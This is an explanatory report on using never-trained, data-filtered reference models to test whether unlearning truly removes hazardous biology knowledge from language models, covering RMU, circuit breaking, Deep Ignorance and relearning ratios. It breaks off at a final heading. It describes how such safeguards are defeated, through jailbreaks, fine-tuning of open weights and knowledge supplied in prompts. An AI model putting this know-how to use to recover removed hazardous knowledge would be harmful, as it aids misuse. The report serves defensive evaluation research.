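# Never-trained reference models as a test of whether knowledge has been removed from a language model

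## Hidden knowledge, removed knowledge and the need for a comparison model

A never-trained reference model is a language model whose training data left out a chosen body of knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons. It otherwise matches a second model, which learned that knowledge and then underwent a treatment meant to remove it. Researchers compare the two to test whether the treatment worked. If the treated model relearns that knowledge much faster than the reference model learns it for the first time, or produces facts that nobody retaught it, the knowledge was probably still in the model.

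A comparison model is necessary because a language model can contain information that ordinary questioning does not reveal. This hidden knowledge is harmless only until someone finds a way to extract it, and the people most likely to try are those the removal treatment was meant to stop.

### Weights, training and retraining

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set most of them during pretraining, when the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and at each point outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half for the right token means a loss of about 0.69, and a probability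 of one in a hundred means about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A model acquires most of what it can report about viruses or the founding dates of international bodies as a by-product of learning to predict text.

Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Other people can use it to undo this change. When a developer publishes a model's weights ("open weights"), anyone who downloads them has nearly everything needed for further training, since the code is free and a short run needs little hardware. The model's refusals don't prevent this, because the weights produce them and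 training changes the weights. Developers who keep their weights private face a lesser form of this problem if they let customers fine-tune a model through an online service.

### Unlearning, and a test score that is hard to read

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. The problem is that a model can stop showing knowledge it still has.

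*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) supplied a standard test for hazardous knowledge and a standard method for unlearning it. The published version of the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which uses the test, puts the biology part, WMDP-Bio, at about 1,270 questions. Experts wrote questions on precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge, and removed any that reviewers thought sensitive, so that researchers could share the test openly. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

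The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model further to change its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes at each layer. The training pushes the activations on forget-domain text (the material to be removed) toward one fixed random direction and makes them very large, which leaves the later layers little usable information. A second term in the loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell by one point.

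*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to harmful output in general. Its method, circuit breaking, trains a model until its activations on harmful text are at right angles to those of the original model, again with a term that preserves activations on harmless text. It aims to interrupt a harmful answer as the model starts to write it, which a method can do without removing the underlying information.

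Both the test and RMU are still in regular use. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) evaluated a new unlearning method on WMDP and, for its two larger models, compared the method only with RMU.

Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score, such as 31.2%, likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They recognized that a model might instead keep the information and decline to use it, so they trained probes, small classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This check was reasonable but not conclusive. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that other researchers extracted the supposedly missing knowledge from RMU models with hand-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a safeguard.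 Knowledge can therefore remain in the weights even when a model scores low and probes fail to find it.

### The missing baseline

Fine-tuning seems to be a more decisive test. Suppose a tester takes the Zephyr model that now scores 31%, trains it on virology papers for an hour, and finds that it scores 58% on the same questions. (The hour and the 58% are invented for illustration.) The gain could mean that the model had the knowledge all along, since an hour seems too short to learn that much virology.

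The tester also needs to know how long a model would take to learn the topic for the first time. A model trained on much of the web already has plenty of general biology and can read a methods section. Perhaps an hour of fine-tuning on virology papers is enough to raise its score from near chance to 58%, even if it had never been trained on the topic. The same score could therefore mean either that fine-tuning uncovered old knowledge or that it supplied new knowledge.

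Comparing the treated model with a never-trained reference distinguishes hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. The reference is trained on the same papers for the same hour. If its score rises from 30% to 57%, that training is enough to explain the treated model's recovery. If its score reaches only 36%, the treated model had a large head start, most likely from its original training.

Deeb and Roger made this criticism in the first version of their paper. Earlier researchers had counted the fine-tuning steps a model needs to regain its accuracy, and Deeb and Roger wrote that the main problem with this was the "lack of a reliable baseline for comparison". A relearning time is meaningful only when compared with the time a model never trained on the knowledge would take. Measuring that time requires another pretraining run on data without the dangerous parts, which they regard as impractical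 given the size of pretraining datasets. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, also call retraining from scratch computationally infeasible in most cases. Deeb and Roger instead trained on some of the removed facts and tested on others, chosen so that learning the first group doesn't help a model guess the second.

### Two definitions of removal

So far, "removed" has had its everyday meaning. Researchers have defined it more precisely in two ways, and a treatment can meet one definition but not the other.

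The older definition of unlearning comes from privacy regulation and the need to remove particular training examples from systems already in service, according to Lizzo and Heck. Let $D$ be the full training data, $D_f$ the part to forget and $D_r$ the rest. The obvious standard is a model retrained from scratch on $D_r$, which $D_f$ cannot have influenced. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines unlearning as successful if its result is indistinguishable from that retrained model. Because training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), the comparison is between two distributions of models rather than two individual models.

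Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, wrote the condition for neural networks as

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w))\mid D)\;\|\;P(f(S_0(w))\mid D_r)\big)=0.$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights after training, $S$ for the unlearning treatment, and $f$ for a "readout", which is anything an attacker might compute from the weights. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero only when they coincide. The never-trained model gets its own treatment, $S_0$, because $S$ may leave marks of its own. If $S$ adds random noise to the weights, for instance, the right comparison is with a never-trained model that also carries noise. $S_0$ must not use $D_f$, because otherwise one could leave the original model untouched, let $S_0$ retrain on all the data, and declare a perfect match.

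Under this definition, the goal is a model that retains nothing from the deleted data, but such a model may still classify that data correctly. In one experiment, Golatkar and colleagues set out to remove the influence of 100 pictures of one celebrity from a classifier of ten famous faces. A network retrained without those pictures still got about 85% of them right because it had learned the same face from other photographs. A treated network that got every one of them wrong would not have met the definition, and its errors would have given an attacker a hint about which pictures someone had wanted removed.

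Deeb and Roger start from a question instead of a dataset. Was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or in 1949? The answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it was 1949 and the training documents reported that year instead. Train a model in each world and give both the same unlearning treatment. If the treatment removed the answer, a person with complete access to the weights could do no better than guess which world a model came from. The weights may still differ through the accidents of training, but not in a way that depends on the year. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training and $U$ for the treatment, the condition is

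$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

The quantity $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is one bit when the weights always reveal the answer and zero when they have been fully cleaned. If an attacker can recover the answers to many such two-way questions with 90% accuracy, the treated weights must hold at least 0.53 bits per question on average.

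Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows what the organization is can tell that it was not founded a million years ago. This follows from general knowledge the developer wants to keep, so the weights will contain some information about the answer however thorough the removal is. General knowledge does not help in choosing between 1948 and 1949.

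Golatkar and colleagues proved that a readout can give no more information about any property of the forgotten data than the divergence in their condition, averaged over the possible choices of that data. So if a treated model matches the never-trained one exactly, the mutual information is zero, provided the answer appears only in $D_f$.

That proviso matters because nobody can list every passage on the web that bears on making a pathogen more transmissible, whereas someone who asks a company to delete their records can point to the records. If a developer deletes the World Health Organization's own website from the data and retrains, the new model will still learn from an encyclopedia that the organization was founded in 1948. This is perfect unlearning under the privacy definition, since the result is the retrained model, but it achieves nothing under Deeb and Roger's definition, since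 the model still knows the date. Their definition better describes what a developer wants for hazardous knowledge. It also means that a model counts as a never-trained reference only if the knowledge is missing from all its data, including the places nobody thought to look.

The implication also fails in the other direction. Replacing all the weights with random numbers reduces the mutual information to zero, but the result is nothing like a retrained model. A less extreme case came up in the comments under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post that accompanied Deeb and Roger's paper. One reader imagined cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model with a "magical scalpel". The cut might leave a hole shaped so that a little fine-tuning on Harry Potter text would restore the rest. It would then be unclear whether the knowledge had ever left. The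 reply was that if the knowledge is so easy to restore, one should not be confident that a person misusing the model couldn't restore it too.

The reply seems right if the hole lets the model produce facts that nobody retaught, because the hole's shape then depends on those facts and the mutual information was never zero. But a hole might only speed up the learning of whatever the tester teaches, true or false. Such a model would meet Deeb and Roger's definition and still relearn faster than a never-trained reference. Fast relearning is therefore direct evidence that a treated model differs from the reference, and good but less direct evidence that the answers survived.

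A tester cannot check either condition directly. The privacy definition at least describes a model that could be built, while Deeb and Roger's definition refers to an alternative history, and testers cannot train a model in one. Deeb and Roger instead estimate the mutual information by attacking the model. High accuracy on the removed facts shows that the mutual information is high, while accuracy near chance suggests either that it is low or that the attack was too weak. A reference model helps with that ambiguity because it shows how a model without the information behaves under the same attack.

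### Relearn time in image classifiers

Relearn time came into use around 2020 for small image classifiers. Training a second network without the forgotten pictures was easy, so the early work had a baseline that was later missing for language models.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, a 2020 computer vision conference paper, used relearn time as one of several measures. Golatkar and colleagues treated a network, trained it again on the forgotten images, and counted the epochs (full passes through the data) until the loss on those images fell to a fixed threshold. They compared their own noise-adding methods with simpler ones, such as training to increase the loss on the forgotten images, training with random labels, and deleting the forgotten class from the network's final layer. Judged by errors, the simple methods did well at forgetting a whole person. Networks treated with two of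 these three got essentially every picture of that person wrong, as did a network retrained without the person, and the random-label network got 90% wrong. But networks treated with any of the simple methods quickly recovered perfect performance, while those treated with the noise-adding methods took longer, and their relearn times were closer to that of the network that had never seen the pictures.

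Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) made the comparison tighter in *Forgetting Outside the Box*. They trained networks on 500 images and had them forget 25. They counted a network as having relearned the forgotten images once its loss on them reached the original network's level. They ran each experiment three times and drew the reference's average and spread as a band on the charts. A treated network had forgotten properly if it fell inside the band and was leaking information if it fell outside. A band was better than a single line because two networks trained on identical data can relearn at somewhat different speeds.

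All this was feasible because the networks already had general visual skills from an earlier round of training, and the reference only had to repeat the short last stage. Even so, Chundawat and colleagues proposed a new unlearning score in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (2023) and presented it as an advantage that the score did not need the "expensive retrained model". A reference for a language model takes far more compute, because the model learns the dangerous knowledge during pretraining and the reference has to repeat that stage.

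One could make the comparison with little compute by fine-tuning a language model on invented facts and then unlearning them. But the results of Deeb and Roger suggest that tests on facts learned in an extra fine-tuning stage may overestimate how well unlearning holds up on facts learned in pretraining, which are the ones that matter here.

### What a fair reference must share with the defended model

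*Forgetting Outside the Box* describes its reference as a model "trained in the same setting" without the forgotten data. That phrase is nearly specific enough for a classifier trained on 500 images, but it leaves many choices open for a language model, and each can distort the test's result. This report calls the model under test the defended model because some treatments, such as circuit breaking, are not meant to remove anything.

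The reference model must have the same architecture as the model being tested, including the number of weights and the way it splits text into tokens, because models of different sizes learn at different speeds. It must also train on the same number of tokens. If the developer removes 5% of the text without replacing it, the reference gets less training and may learn virology slowly for that reason alone, so other text should fill the gap. The optimizer, the learning rate schedule and any later instruction tuning should be the same too. A reference that has had no practice with multiple-choice questions could score badly on WMDP-Bio because of the format, and a tester would mistake that for ignorance of biology.

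The reference model must be trained without the forget-domain text at every stage, and ideally its training should match the defended model's in every other way. This is difficult because there is no sharp boundary between dangerous virology and ordinary virology. If a developer removes too much text, the reference lacks background knowledge and learns the subject slowly, so a defended model whose knowledge really was removed will seem to have some left. If the developer removes too little, the reference picks up some of the target knowledge and learns quickly, so a defended model with plenty of hidden knowledge looks clean. Developers usually approximate the reference with a filtered model, which they pretrain after an automatic filter has taken out text on the topic, but such a filter can remove too much of some material and too little of other material at the same time.

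Even when the data are perfect, the defended model has been through an unlearning treatment and the reference has not. The privacy definition allows for this through $S_0$, the treatment that does not use the forgotten data. A tester cannot just run RMU on the reference, because RMU trains on forget-domain papers, which the reference was built to avoid. Running RMU on an unrelated topic is closer to what the definition permits, and would show how much the treatment itself changes the speed of later learning.

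The relearning test should also use the same text and finishing score for both models. But testers should tune the learning rate separately for each, because a rate that suits one model may stall the other, and an attacker would also look for the best rate. Deeb and Roger tried several rates and kept the one that recovered the most knowledge.

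## Building a model that never saw the knowledge

In August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most fully documented attempt to build a filtered model for hazardous knowledge. They pretrained a set of language models with 6.9 billion weights each. One learned from ordinary web text and scientific papers, and the others learned from the same material after a filter removed documents related to biological threats. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether an attacker would struggle to retrain a filtered model, but they also offered the models as a test bed for unlearning.

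### A blocklist and a classifier

The pretraining data contained about 410 million documents, and running a large model on all of them would have taken too much compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the difficulties of filtering at this scale. O'Brien and colleagues reduced the compute needed by running a crude test on every document and a better one only on those the first flagged.

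O'Brien and colleagues defined the target as the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. The benchmark's makers share a corpus of 24,453 scientific papers on its topics, including the papers the questions are based on, and another 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from 15,231 papers in the first group and held others back for tuning and testing. They gave the papers one at a time to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and told it to list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, the same model judged whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. To exclude terms that were too common in general biology, the researchers also required at least 40% of a term's occurrences to be in the threat-related papers. This left 6,178 terms. Some are narrow, such as "filoviruses", but others, such as "bioinformatics" and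 "inactivated vaccine", often appear in harmless writing.

Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks. A string search was therefore enough to clear 91.58% of the pretraining documents.

The better test was a classifier, ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed to label text rather than write it. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labeled documents. Because the same information might appear on the web in forms other than scientific papers, they had a language model rewrite the threat-related papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and Llama 3.3 70B had labeled. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and gives each chunk a probability of being threat-related. The filter removes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, or about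 1%. The threshold is low so that the filter misses as little threat-related text as possible, though it also removes a good deal of harmless text. The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the compute for training a model.

The researchers built several filters from the two tests. Their strong filter uses the blocklist alone and removes every flagged document, which is 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in annealing, a short final stage of training on higher-quality text. Their weak filter does the same in pretraining, but in annealing it removes a flagged document only if the classifier also flags it, which reduces the share of annealing documents removed to 4.96%. An "extra weak" version uses the classifier in both stages and raises its threshold to 0.5, which removes 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

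### Keeping everything else the same

All the models have the same architecture and training settings, and all train on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so the filtered models make slightly more than one pass through it and train on some text twice. Most of what the weak filter removed from the annealing data was scientific writing, so O'Brien and colleagues replaced it with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared. These replacements kept the share of science about the same, so the filtered model did not get less training on scientific prose in general.

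The researchers also made sure that the unfiltered model learned the knowledge the filtered model was meant to lack. They gave the annealing data a larger share of science than usual, partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP-Bio score, and trained until that score passed 50%.

EleutherAI has released 18 models from the project. The models that stop after pretraining have 101 checkpoints (copies saved at intervals), and the annealed ones have 11. The suite includes the unfiltered model, models with different filters, and versions of both that went through circuit breaking, the safeguard that redirects activations on harmful text. Anyone can therefore download the whole comparison, with the unfiltered model after circuit breaking as the defended model and a filtered model without circuit breaking as a possible reference. To test RMU or a newer method, a researcher can apply it to the unfiltered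 model and use the same reference.

The suite has two limitations. Its models haven't been instruction-tuned, so they often repeat themselves and don't follow requests, and EleutherAI advises testing them with structured benchmarks. The suite also has only one training run for each combination of filters. A tester therefore can't show the reference as a range, as Golatkar and colleagues did, and must guess how much chance might have affected its scores.

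### Checking that the filtered models are ignorant

WMDP-Bio turned out to be a poor test of whether a model lacks knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the questions right. The unfiltered model got 52.8% after 550 billion tokens of training, and the strongly filtered model got 39.9%. The filtered model's score is weak evidence of remaining knowledge, because the longest-answer rule scores higher without using any biology.

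O'Brien and colleagues looked for questions that could be answered without being read by showing three larger language models only the answer options. The models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. In one example, about how an influenza virus copies itself, the correct option is the longest and most detailed of the four. All three models got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the test. Even the strongly filtered model scored 49% on those questions. The researchers removed them and kept the other 868.

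They also rewrote the test in a fill-in form. The model sees the question but no options, and the tester calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation. Long answers are less probable simply because they contain more tokens, so the tester corrects for length. In outline, the model's choice is

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a}\;\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t}\log p(a_t\mid q,a_{<t}),$$

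where $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ in answer $a$, and $|a|$ is the answer's length. The model never sees the four answers together, so it can't choose by comparing them. This version has 1,076 questions, because some make no sense without their options ("all of the above").

The table gives the scores that O'Brien and colleagues and EleutherAI report for the main models. The multiple-choice column covers the 868 remaining questions.

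| Model | Documents removed (pretraining / annealing) | Fill-in | Multiple choice | MMLU (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 36.3% | 43.0% | 44.9% |
| Extra weak filter | 0.94% / 2.02% | 29.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% / 4.96% | 26.8% | 34.0% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% / 9.36% | 24.4% | 35.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | none | 24.4% | 27.4% | 42.7% |
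| Random guessing | | 25% | 25% | 25% |

(The circuit-breaking model in the table also had latent adversarial training, which strengthens the safeguard by disturbing the model's activations while it trains.)

The fill-in scores are the best evidence of ignorance. On 1,076 questions, luck typically moves a guesser's score by about 1.3 percentage points, so neither the weakly nor the strongly filtered model is clearly distinguishable from a guesser. Their general abilities held up. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% over MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading, compared with 57.9% for the weakly filtered model and 55.5% for the strongly filtered one. EleutherAI's researchers were surprised that removing so much text did so little harm, and in their blog post on the *Deep Ignorance* project they conclude that removing too little is probably a more common problem than removing too much.

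The multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret because the filtered models stayed around 9 or 10 points above chance. Either they know some of the material or the remaining questions still contain clues. The second seems more likely because the screening removed only the questions that all three models could guess, leaving those that one or two could guess. The advantage also disappears when the answer options are removed.

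A failed experiment suggests the same thing. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reduce a filtered model's knowledge further by writing false versions of the threat-related papers and mixing them into its annealing data, but its scores often rose. False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, and the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the test. If so, a score on this benchmark can rise without any gain in the knowledge it is supposed to measure.

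O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered model scored lower because the filter had removed too much exam-style text. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points and the gap stayed at about 10, so a shortage of such text doesn't explain the lower score.

These checks are limited by the unfiltered model's poor performance. It answers only 36% of the fill-in questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that had far more training, answers 46% correctly. The unfiltered model therefore scores only about 12 points above chance, the score expected without the knowledge. A filtered model that had learned a tenth of the same knowledge would score about 1 point above chance, and this test would not detect the difference.

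The circuit-breaking row shows that a lower score doesn't necessarily mean less knowledge. The circuit-breaking model learned from all the threat-related text, yet on multiple choice it scores 7 or 8 points below the models that never saw the filtered documents. Its training data can't explain the gap. The safeguard probably disrupts its processing of biology questions so badly that it can't use the clues that let a model without the knowledge make an educated guess.

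### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering by whole document is imprecise. A news story about a refugee camp may contain two sentences on a parasitic disease, and the filter must either discard the story or keep those sentences. A model can learn from fragments this small. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from training data that was supposed to be English, because some English documents quoted a French sentence or two.

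Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were small, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and too weak to test for dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as a harmless forget domain and tried to preserve the neighboring field of biology. Medical text was spread thinly through their data. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, and roughly another 40% had some but no more than a tenth. A filter that classified whole documents flagged 18% of them, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

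Nobody has hand-labeled medical tokens in bulk, so Rathi and Radford got their labels from the internals of another model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They found 600 features related to medicine and labeled a token as medical if at least two of them responded to it very strongly. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens with a weaker response, so that it would cover "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running Gemma over the whole pretraining set would have taken too much compute, so they used it to label a sample of about 8 million tokens and trained a much smaller classifier on that sample to label the rest.

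They then compared two ways of keeping a flagged token from teaching the model anything. In loss masking, the token stays in the text but drops out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. Training never rewards the model for predicting a medical token. In removal, $m_t$ is also 0, but a meaningless placeholder takes the token's place, so the model doesn't see it either.

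Suppose the filter flags only "metformin" in the invented sentence "She had started taking metformin, so she watched her sugar." With loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict "metformin", but the word remains in the input when the model is trained to predict "sugar". Linking the two lowers the loss, so training can still teach the model something about what metformin is for. Removal leaves a gap where the drug's name was, so the model can't learn that link from the sentence, but the surrounding text makes less sense. Removal is the better choice for a never-trained reference because the model should not acquire the knowledge by any route.

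At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not get noticeably worse at subjects outside biology and medicine. Their free answers differed in how far they were from correct. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with a bacterium. The model trained with document filtering also mentioned food but named the wrong microbes. The loss-masking model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the removal model repeated phrases about cell division.

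The filtered models could still recognize medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer others, and the model trained with token removal learned this better than the unfiltered one. They suggest that it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. In a separate experiment with smaller models, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective, so a developer can't turn an ordinary half-trained model into a good reference by filtering the rest of its training data.

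The method has since become a baseline for other work. *DETER* (November 2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pretraining, compares its technique with token filtering on medical text.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Exam scores can't fall any further once a model reaches chance, so Rathi and Radford also measured ignorance by how much computation the filter wastes. For their largest model, they report a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text with token removal, compared with about 30-fold with document filtering.

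The calculation starts with the unfiltered models. Larger models with more training have a lower loss on medical text, and the relationship is close to a straight line when both loss and compute are on logarithmic scales. In symbols, $L_b(C)\propto C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the compute spent on training and $\alpha$ is the steepness of the line. Next, take a filtered model that used compute $C_f$ and measure its medical loss, $L_f$. The line for the unfiltered models gives the compute $C_b$ at which one of them would have had the same loss. The slowdown is

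$$\frac{C_f}{C_b}=\left(\frac{L_f}{L_b(C_f)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Rathi and Radford used a standard recipe in which compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 20 million weights instead of 1.8 billion.

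The exponent $1/\alpha$ turns modest differences in loss into enormous differences in compute. If $\alpha$ were 0.05 (a value chosen for illustration), a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss 56% above the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss 19% above it. Token removal is clearly better than document filtering, but the roughly 200-fold ratio between their slowdowns exaggerates how much better. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to depend on extending the measured line to models smaller than any in the series, since it implies an equivalent model of 20 million weights and the smallest one measured has 61 million.

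It compares two ways of pretraining from scratch, so it also doesn't estimate how much work an attacker would have to do. An attacker starts from a finished model that has already learned English and some biology. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers, filtering had about a tenfold advantage over RMU.

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, and this trend is probably more informative than the number. It is encouraging for anyone who wants a reference model at the scale of commercial models. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a lot from the few passages the filters miss.

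### What ignorance in the weights does not cover

Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning specific facts but not from picking up harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-weight models from another research group, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After fine-tuning, the filtered model complied with harmful requests almost as easily as the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. The researchers' explanation is that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no particular information. A never-trained reference therefore makes sense for virology but is doubtful for toxicity.

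Even for virology, filtering only keeps the knowledge out of the model's weights, and a user can still supply it in the prompt. Casper's statement in the University of Oxford (2025) announcement of the project is therefore too strong when it says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from the abstracts of threat-related papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. In the closed-book version the model sees only the question, and in the open-book version it also sees the abstract. The filtered models scored near chance on the closed-book version but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version. They hadn't learned the virology, but they could still find the answer in the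 abstract.

Circuit breaking did better here. Models with that safeguard failed many of the questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because the safeguard disrupts the processing of biological text regardless of its source. A filtered model with circuit breaking added resisted both kinds of question. But no model in the study, with any combination of defenses, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

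How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help, so the model adds little. That is fair when the answer is a phrase in the abstract, but less reassuring when someone has the paper and can't follow it, since language models are good at explaining difficult texts. A filtered model's ability to use text it is given could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could serve the model to everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts.

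## Comparing relearning speed with the never-trained model

A tester can measure how quickly a defended model recovers by comparing it with a filtered model. The tester trains both models on the same text until they reach the same score, then divides the number of tokens the defended model needed by the number the filtered model needed. If the defended model needed only a seventh as many tokens, it almost certainly had a head start from its original training.

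### The relearning ratio

The tester first chooses a target score, usually the unfiltered model's loss on forget-domain text that no model in the comparison trains on. A model that reaches this loss predicts text about the subject as well as a model that learned the subject and never underwent unlearning, so reaching the target counts as full recovery. An exam score would also work, but it is noisier than a loss averaged over thousands of articles, which changes fairly smoothly during training.

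The tester then fine-tunes both models on the same forget-domain text, stopping at intervals to measure the loss, and repeats this with several learning rates. Only the fastest run for each model counts. In symbols,

$$T_M(s)=\min_{\eta}\,n_M(s,\eta),\qquad \rho(s)=\frac{T_D(s)}{T_R(s)},$$

where $n_M(s,\eta)$ is the number of tokens that model $M$ needs to reach score $s$ at learning rate $\eta$, $D$ is the defended model and $R$ is the reference. The quantity $\rho$ is the relearning ratio. A ratio near 1 means that the defended model learns no faster than a model that never had the knowledge, and a ratio well below 1 suggests hidden knowledge. Some defended models have ratios above 1, which is harder to interpret than it looks.

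The search over learning rates matters because a badly chosen rate can produce a low ratio even when the defended model has no hidden knowledge. As an invented example, suppose both models need 50 million tokens at their best rates, but the tester uses a rate that suits only the defended model, and the reference takes 200 million. The ratio is then 0.25, and the tester wrongly reports hidden knowledge. A rate that suits only the reference would conceal hidden knowledge by raising the ratio.

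Sometimes the tester runs out of time or text before a model reaches the target. If the reference hasn't reached it after 300 million tokens, then $T_R$ is more than 300 million and the ratio $T_D/T_R$ is less than $T_D$ divided by 300 million. This upper bound is often enough, since a tester looking for hidden knowledge only needs to show that the ratio is small. If the defended model doesn't reach the target, the tester has only a lower bound on the ratio and can't tell whether a better attack would have succeeded.

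### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made this comparison with small models of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's automatic classifier labeled each article by topic. Biology was the forget domain, and its articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The unfiltered model trained on every article, and the weakly filtered model trained on all but the biology articles. The strictly filtered model's training data also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, which were the most likely to mention biology in passing. All three models trained for the same number of steps.

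The defended model was the unfiltered model after RMU. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's. Each step contained about 260,000 biology tokens. The table gives their reported counts and the ratios calculated from them.

| Model | Steps to target | Biology tokens | Ratio to weak filter | Ratio to strict filter |
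|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, then RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 1 | 0.92 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1.08 | 1 |

The RMU model needed about a seventh as much text as the filtered models. The encyclopedia dataset held 3.7 billion tokens, about 137 million of them biology. The strictly filtered model had to train on two-thirds as much biology as the encyclopedia contains, which is plausible for a model that has already learned English but is learning biology from scratch. The RMU model needed less than a tenth as much as the encyclopedia contains.

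A ratio of 0.14 means that the RMU model needed 86% less training than the never-trained model to learn the biology. The share of the biology that survived RMU could be far from 86%, because the last few facts about a subject may take much more text to learn than the first few.

The step counts are also coarse. All are multiples of 25, so Shilov and colleagues probably checked the loss only every 25 steps. If so, the RMU model could have reached the target anywhere between steps 25 and 50, and the ratio of its count to the strict filter's could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.15. They also report no search over learning rates. The chosen rate could explain the result only if it slowed the filtered models about sevenfold compared with the RMU model. This seems unlikely for models with the same architecture and nearly the same training, but nobody has ruled it out.

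The remaining row in the table is Selective GradienT Masking, the method the paper proposes. During pretraining, articles labeled as biology adjust only a small set of weights reserved for them (one of 32 attention heads in each layer, and 64 of 4,096 units in another part of the layer). After training, the developer sets those weights to zero. The resulting model took as long to relearn biology as the strictly filtered one. It took 1.08 times as long as the weakly filtered one, but the difference is a single 25-step interval, so the ratio is best treated as 1.

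### One defended model, three references

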